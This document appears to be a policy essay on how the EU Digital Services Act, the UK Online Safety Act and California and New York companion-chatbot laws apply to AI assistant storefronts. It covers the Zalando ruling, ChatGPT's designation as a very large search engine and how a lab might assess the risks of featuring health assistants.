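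Zalando sells its own goods and lets outside sellers offer theirs through a partner programme. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains why the General Court upheld the shop's designation as a very large platform. Zalando checked the sellers' pictures and descriptions against its commercial requirements, and sometimes changed or added to them. But the information came at least partly from the sellers, so the shop was an online platform for their products, though not for the goods Zalando sold itself.

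The other dispute was over how many users to count. More than 83 million people a month used the shop, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the partner programme's share of sales. The court allowed the Commission to count everyone, because Zalando couldn't say which users had seen outside sellers' information. For some products, Zalando and outside sellers shared a page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

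The DSA bases these duties on a platform's size, so the judges didn't need to measure the risks of Zalando's shop, and their ruling doesn't show that it was dangerous. They reasoned that a marketplace with at least 45 million users can expose a large part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products. The same court took this view of Amazon two months later. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon’s action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025), lawmakers were entitled to treat all very large platforms alike, including marketplaces.

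Curation still matters once the duties apply, because measures under Article 35 have to be proportionate. A store with careful reviews and few failures should have less left to fix. Zalando is still trying to avoid the duties altogether, and appealed in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*.

The argument from curation is weaker for assistants than for clothes. A jacket doesn't change after Zalando has checked it, but an assistant's answers can. Hundreds of assistants may also share a base model and make the same mistake, whereas one seller's faulty zip doesn't make another's faulty. A lab that checks assistants one at a time could miss the common cause of their failures.

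### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to get such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but fewer than Google Search (364 million).

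The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to users' questions, "including by searching the web", and so is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December, while the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says "by January 2027".

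The main alternative was to classify ChatGPT as a platform. While the Commission was still deciding, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* called that outcome likely but noted that the tool was a special case. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Platforms host content from their users, so the label might have implied that ChatGPT's answers were third-party content that OpenAI only hosted.

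That argument has some political force but is legally weak, because the hosting exemption doesn't depend on the Commission's designation. A designated platform can lack the exemption for some of its content, as Zalando does for its own goods. OpenAI would still have had to explain how a sentence generated by its own model was information provided by a user.

The search label also has a drawback. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She worries that the strictest duties won't cover risks such as emotional dependence and manipulative design. These are among the main risks of companion assistants, which people use for conversation rather than web search.

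### Whether the plugin directory is covered

It is unclear what the designation means for OpenAI's storefront. The full decision might clarify this, but the Commission announced the designation before releasing the text, and The Next Web still hadn't seen it in early September. Three readings are plausible.

One argument is that the directory is a "related system" under Article 34, which covers risks from a designated service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function could qualify, and a similar argument works for plugins. If the man with the bad back asks ChatGPT to look up painkiller doses, it might search the web and also suggest the publisher's plugin. The suggestion is part of what the search service does for him, so it would be odd to assess the links in the answer but not the plugin beside them.

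A Commission official made a similar point in 2023, saying that the DSA's obligations would cover systems such as ChatGPT if they were linked with Google, Bing or YouTube, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*.

But the Commission sometimes treats parts of an app as separate services. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging, and it designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of the 51.7 million users of Channels, its public broadcasting feature. Someone browsing plugins in the directory isn't searching the web, so OpenAI could argue that the directory is separate from search, just as WhatsApp's private messaging is separate from Channels.

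On the second reading, the directory is itself an online platform. Lorente and Gardhouse argued this for custom GPTs on the grounds that builders ask OpenAI to store them and anyone with an account can use the public ones. A plugin's listing and written skills fit that description too, even if its server is elsewhere.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers GPTs as a separate service, "a catalog of GPTs made by builders", and mentions both the section OpenAI selects and the popularity leaderboard. According to the letter, the report supports compliance with Article 24, which applies to online platforms. The letter doesn't list the app directory, which opened two weeks before the end of the reporting period.

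As a platform, the directory would have to explain its recommendations under Article 27. It would have the other duties only if the directory itself had 45 million users and the Commission designated it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how many users the directory has. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search for the six months to 30 September 2026, but no figure for GPTs or plugins. If all the directory's users also used ChatGPT search, about 24% of ChatGPT search's users would be enough to reach the threshold.

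Whether the total reaches 45 million would depend on who counts as a user. If only people who open a plugin count, the total could be well below that. But people can count as users just for seeing the information a platform hosts, which could include everyone to whom ChatGPT has suggested a plugin. *Zalando* suggests that OpenAI should keep records of who has seen builders' content, because otherwise the Commission might count everyone.

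On the third reading, the directory has no systemic duties. The DSA's definition of a platform excludes a feature that is minor or purely ancillary to another service and can't be used without it, such as the comments section of an online newspaper. People can't use the directory without ChatGPT. But a storefront that gives outside firms access to ChatGPT's users is hard to describe as minor, especially since OpenAI has reported on the directory's predecessor as a separate service.

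The best answer probably combines the first two readings. Suggestions that appear during a search are a related system, and OpenAI should assess them with the rest of ChatGPT. The directory page is a platform with ordinary duties unless it has enough users to fall under the stricter ones. That would leave an awkward gap, because a plugin would get a full risk assessment when the model suggests it but perhaps not when OpenAI's staff put it on the main page.

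### User-made chatbots in the United Kingdom

The UK regulator Ofcom has been clearer about who provides a chatbot's words. In an open letter of November 2024, it explained that a service where people create chatbots and make them available to others is a "user-to-user" service under the Online Safety Act, the category that covers social media and similar sites. Ofcom treats anything these chatbots generate as user-generated content, just as if a person had posted it.

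Ofcom uses the classification to impose duties on the company that runs the service, whereas critics of the platform label in Brussels feared it would be a concession. The company must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it, and it has further duties if children are likely to use the service. Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Neither the duties nor the fines require a finding that the company wrote the chatbot's answers or featured the chatbot.

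The Act covers fewer kinds of harm than the DSA. If the painkiller assistant gives an adult the wrong dose by mistake, it probably hasn't produced illegal content. For children, the Act's list of harmful content includes material that encourages someone to take a substance in a physically harmful quantity. An answer telling a 15-year-old to take twelve tablets might qualify, although the lab could argue that a mistaken answer doesn't "encourage" an overdose.

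The Act also left out chatbots that talk to one person at a time, don't search the web and don't produce pornography. In February 2026 the UK government said it would extend the illegal-content duties to all AI chatbot providers. This would affect a lab's own chatbot more than its storefront, because Ofcom already considers publicly shared assistants to be covered.

### Who is the "operator" under US companion-chatbot laws

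US states have taken a narrower approach, with laws for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes some systems, such as customer service bots.

SB 243 places its duties on the "operator", which it defines as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The AI industry often uses that word for the builder instead. Under the law, a platform is anything that lets people engage with companion chatbots. When an outsider writes a character's description on Character.AI, the operator is Character Technologies, because the outsider hasn't made a platform available to anyone.

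An operator must have a procedure for preventing its chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. It must make clear that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. These duties apply before anyone is hurt, and an injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

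A storefront could come under this law because of what its builders make. OpenAI prohibits GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, but Rodriguez and colleagues found many of them in the GPT Store. The law's definition depends on what a system is capable of, not on what the company intended, so it wouldn't help OpenAI much to argue that it never meant to offer a companion platform. A painkiller assistant that only answers questions about doses wouldn't count as a companion.

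It is less clear who the operator is when a firm runs its own companion service and connects it to ChatGPT through a plugin. The firm makes the service available, and the lab lets people reach it through ChatGPT. Both could be operators, and each would need to know which of them handles messages about suicide.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an operator as someone who "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user. That definition fits a lab that runs the model for every conversation, but a builder could arguably "provide" a companion too. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Under both laws, a lab has the same duties for a companion at the bottom of its search results as for one on its front page.

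### What a risk assessment of featuring would contain

Neither state law requires a lab to study its ranking, but Article 34 does if the storefront is covered. OpenAI will have few examples to follow. Slaughter and May, a law firm, expects such a study to be harder for AI companies because their systems change quickly and there is little guidance.

The lab would start the assessment by listing every way it features assistants, from staff picks to suggestions in conversation. For each one, it would record how many people in the EU see it, what the system rewards and which subjects it covers. It would then work out how each could cause harm, who would be most at risk and whether builders could manipulate it. It would have to repeat this for different languages, since an assistant that is reliable in English may make more mistakes in Hungarian.

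An entry for health assistants might list the risk that ranking by user satisfaction promotes assistants that sound sure of themselves but recommend unsafe doses.

Under this measure, the lab keeps a health assistant out of every chart, list and suggestion until it passes a dosage test, and removes it from them if it fails a later test. OpenAI already has a similar penalty. Its transparency report for 2024 lists barring a GPT from the store's home page separately from removing it from the store. If the lab demotes an assistant for breaking its rules, the DSA requires the lab to tell the builder why.

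The indicator is the share of featured health assistants' answers that are unsafe. Suppose these assistants answer 200,000 dosage questions a month in the EU. The lab asks them 3,000 realistic questions, divided among them in proportion to their use, and six answers give doses above the official limits. That is 0.2%, or about 400 unsafe answers a month. Because six is a small number, the true monthly figure could plausibly be from about 150 to 870.

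The lab should run the same test on health assistants that it lists but doesn't feature. If only 0.05% of their answers are unsafe, the ranking is probably directing people to worse assistants than they would find without it. If both groups give unsafe answers at the same rate, the ranking isn't making the answers worse, but it may still be leading more people to ask health assistants questions.

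The six failures could also have different causes. If they all come from one assistant, the lab can take it off the main page and contact the publisher. If they come from six assistants with correct reference files, the fault is probably in the base model, and removing those six would leave the same error in every other assistant in the store.
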